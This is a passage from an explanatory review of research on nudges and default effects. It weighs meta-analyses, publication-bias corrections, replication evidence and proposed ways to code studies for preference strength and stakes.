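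Two teams replied that the lower figures were more realistic. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) combined several models of selective publication and estimated an average of 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study.

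Neither reply estimated the effect of defaults separately. Maier and colleagues grouped them under "structure" with techniques such as changing the range of options. The average for that category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 with the most precise results, though the evidence for a real effect was weak for the 0.23 estimate. Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, citing the 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which has the same weakness if the published default studies are a biased selection.

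*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), a well-known comparison of academic and government trials, also provides little evidence about defaults. Its main analysis left them out, and only one of the government trials had tested one. The study covered every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for governments. Their nudges raised the share of people doing what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. In the version published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. They regard 1.4 points as a probable lower bound on what behavioural science can achieve, because the nudge units were rarely free to change a default.

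### Is there publication bias in studies of defaults?

Jachimowicz and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both checked their meta-analyses of defaults for bias and concluded that it was not inflating their averages. Neither team found that smaller studies reported larger effects. Both also used trim-and-fill, which assumes that results should be spread evenly around the average and adds imaginary studies where some seem to be missing. It added studies with large effects to both datasets, raising the average from 0.68 to 0.80 for Jachimowicz and colleagues and from 0.59 to 0.74 for Zhao and colleagues.

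These checks are less reassuring than they look. Kvarven and co-authors compared meta-analyses on 15 psychological topics with large preregistered replications of the same effects, as *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) recounts. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large as the replications did, and neither trim-and-fill nor two other corrections closed much of the gap. If the average default effect were exaggerated by as much, its true d would be about 0.23, or 11 percentage points for an option that about half of people choose. Chandrashekar and colleagues found an 11-point effect when they repeated the organ-donor experiment. But that is a single replication of an experiment with an unusually striking result, so it doesn't show that the whole literature is exaggerated by the same factor.

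Publication bias can't plausibly explain all the evidence for default effects. The effects among Sacramento households and Afghan employees were far larger than chance could produce in trials of that size, and pension and Medicare records show similar effects. Bias could have had more influence on the small experiments that make up much of the collection.

Selection may even bias the estimates in the opposite direction. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), a post on the blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn suggest that many researchers don't bother to study defaults because everyone already knows that they work. They also object to averaging such different nudges. Maier and colleagues estimated that nudges about finance have an effect of exactly zero, with no variation between them. Simmons and colleagues point out that this would have to include defaults in car insurance,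 which seems implausible. The zero estimate also conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that defaults work best in choices about money.

In a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues say that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. They still argue that most published nudges have small effects, and they estimate that only 21.5% have a d above 0.3 after correction.

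### Reanalyses since 2025

Recent work has mostly confirmed that the average effect of nudges is small after correction, but researchers disagree about what that average means. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a study that combined 14 meta-analyses and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change behaviour that affects the climate.

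Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero averages depend on the correction models' questionable assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. Since 91% of the published results are positive, the models imply that researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. The data fit equally well if most nudges do very little, a few (possibly including defaults) do a lot, and hardly any backfire.

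The same article calculates that, even in the critics' own models, nudges with a positive true effect have an average d between 0.26 and 0.44. This average has to be above zero because it includes only positive effects. The calculation shows that the models allow for some effective nudges, but not which ones.

In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) used the data from Mertens and colleagues to study p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until the result is statistically significant. They estimate that p-hacking may have reduced the exaggeration from selective publication by as much as 54%. This can happen when journals publish little except significant results, because a small study that becomes significant by luck must greatly exaggerate the effect, while one that was nearly significant and became so through small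 adjustments exaggerates it less. Their method also assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, and it covers all nudges together.

The popular claim depends less on whether the average effect is overstated than on whether some kinds of study overstate it more than others. If researchers ran small consumer experiments and published only the successes, consumer defaults would look more powerful than environmental ones even if they weren't. Neither meta-analysis of defaults re-estimated its moderator effects after correcting for bias.

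### The coding that would test the claim

Nobody has yet coded the pooled studies for whether preferences were weak or payoffs unclear. Jachimowicz and colleagues made their data public, so other researchers could add these codes without rerunning the experiments. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review about self-regulation, similarly proposes recoding the nudge trials in existing meta-analyses by the kind of self-control each behaviour requires.

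The five conditions need separate codes.

| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Preference strength | How much people would pay or give up to get the option they prefer |
| Preference uncertainty | How many people can't say which option they prefer, or change their answer when asked again |
| Payoff information | How well people do on a test about the consequences, or which facts the researchers gave them |
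| Engagement | Whether people opened the letter or saw the question, and how long they took to decide |
| Stakes | The size of the consequences in money or health, compared with income where possible |

Researchers would have to measure the first three before people saw a default, or in similar people who never saw one. For existing studies that didn't do this, new participants could read a description of each choice without the default and rate how much they would care about the outcome. These participants should not know the study's results, since learning that a default moved 40% of people may lead them to conclude that preferences were weak. This method would work for choices about groceries but poorly for choices about end-of-life care, because healthy volunteers can't represent patients.

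Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest adding a group that must choose without a default, to see what people want. That would help with the scale problem, but it wouldn't measure how strong those preferences are. If half the group chooses each option, everyone may be close to indifferent, or half may be firmly in favour and half firmly against. In the frictional model, the default effect would be very large in the first case and close to zero in the second.

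Even with good codes, studies would still differ in many ways at once. Suppose that in every study the default effect is 20 points smaller among people with strong preferences. If health studies recruit more of these people but also make opting out harder, and the two effects cancel out, a comparison between studies would show no effect of preference strength.

A better meta-analysis would compare people within each study and then pool those comparisons. Each study would have to measure, for example, how strong its participants' preferences are and report the default effect separately for people with strong and weak preferences. In the survey experiment by Van Gestel and colleagues, the difference in the default effect between two such halves of the sample had a margin of error of about 16 points. Pooling ten studies of that size would reduce the margin to about 5 points if the true difference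 were the same in all of them. Mrkva and colleagues' experiments on financial literacy already have the right design, as does Reiter and colleagues' survey of parents, although the survey left out parents who firmly opposed the vaccine.
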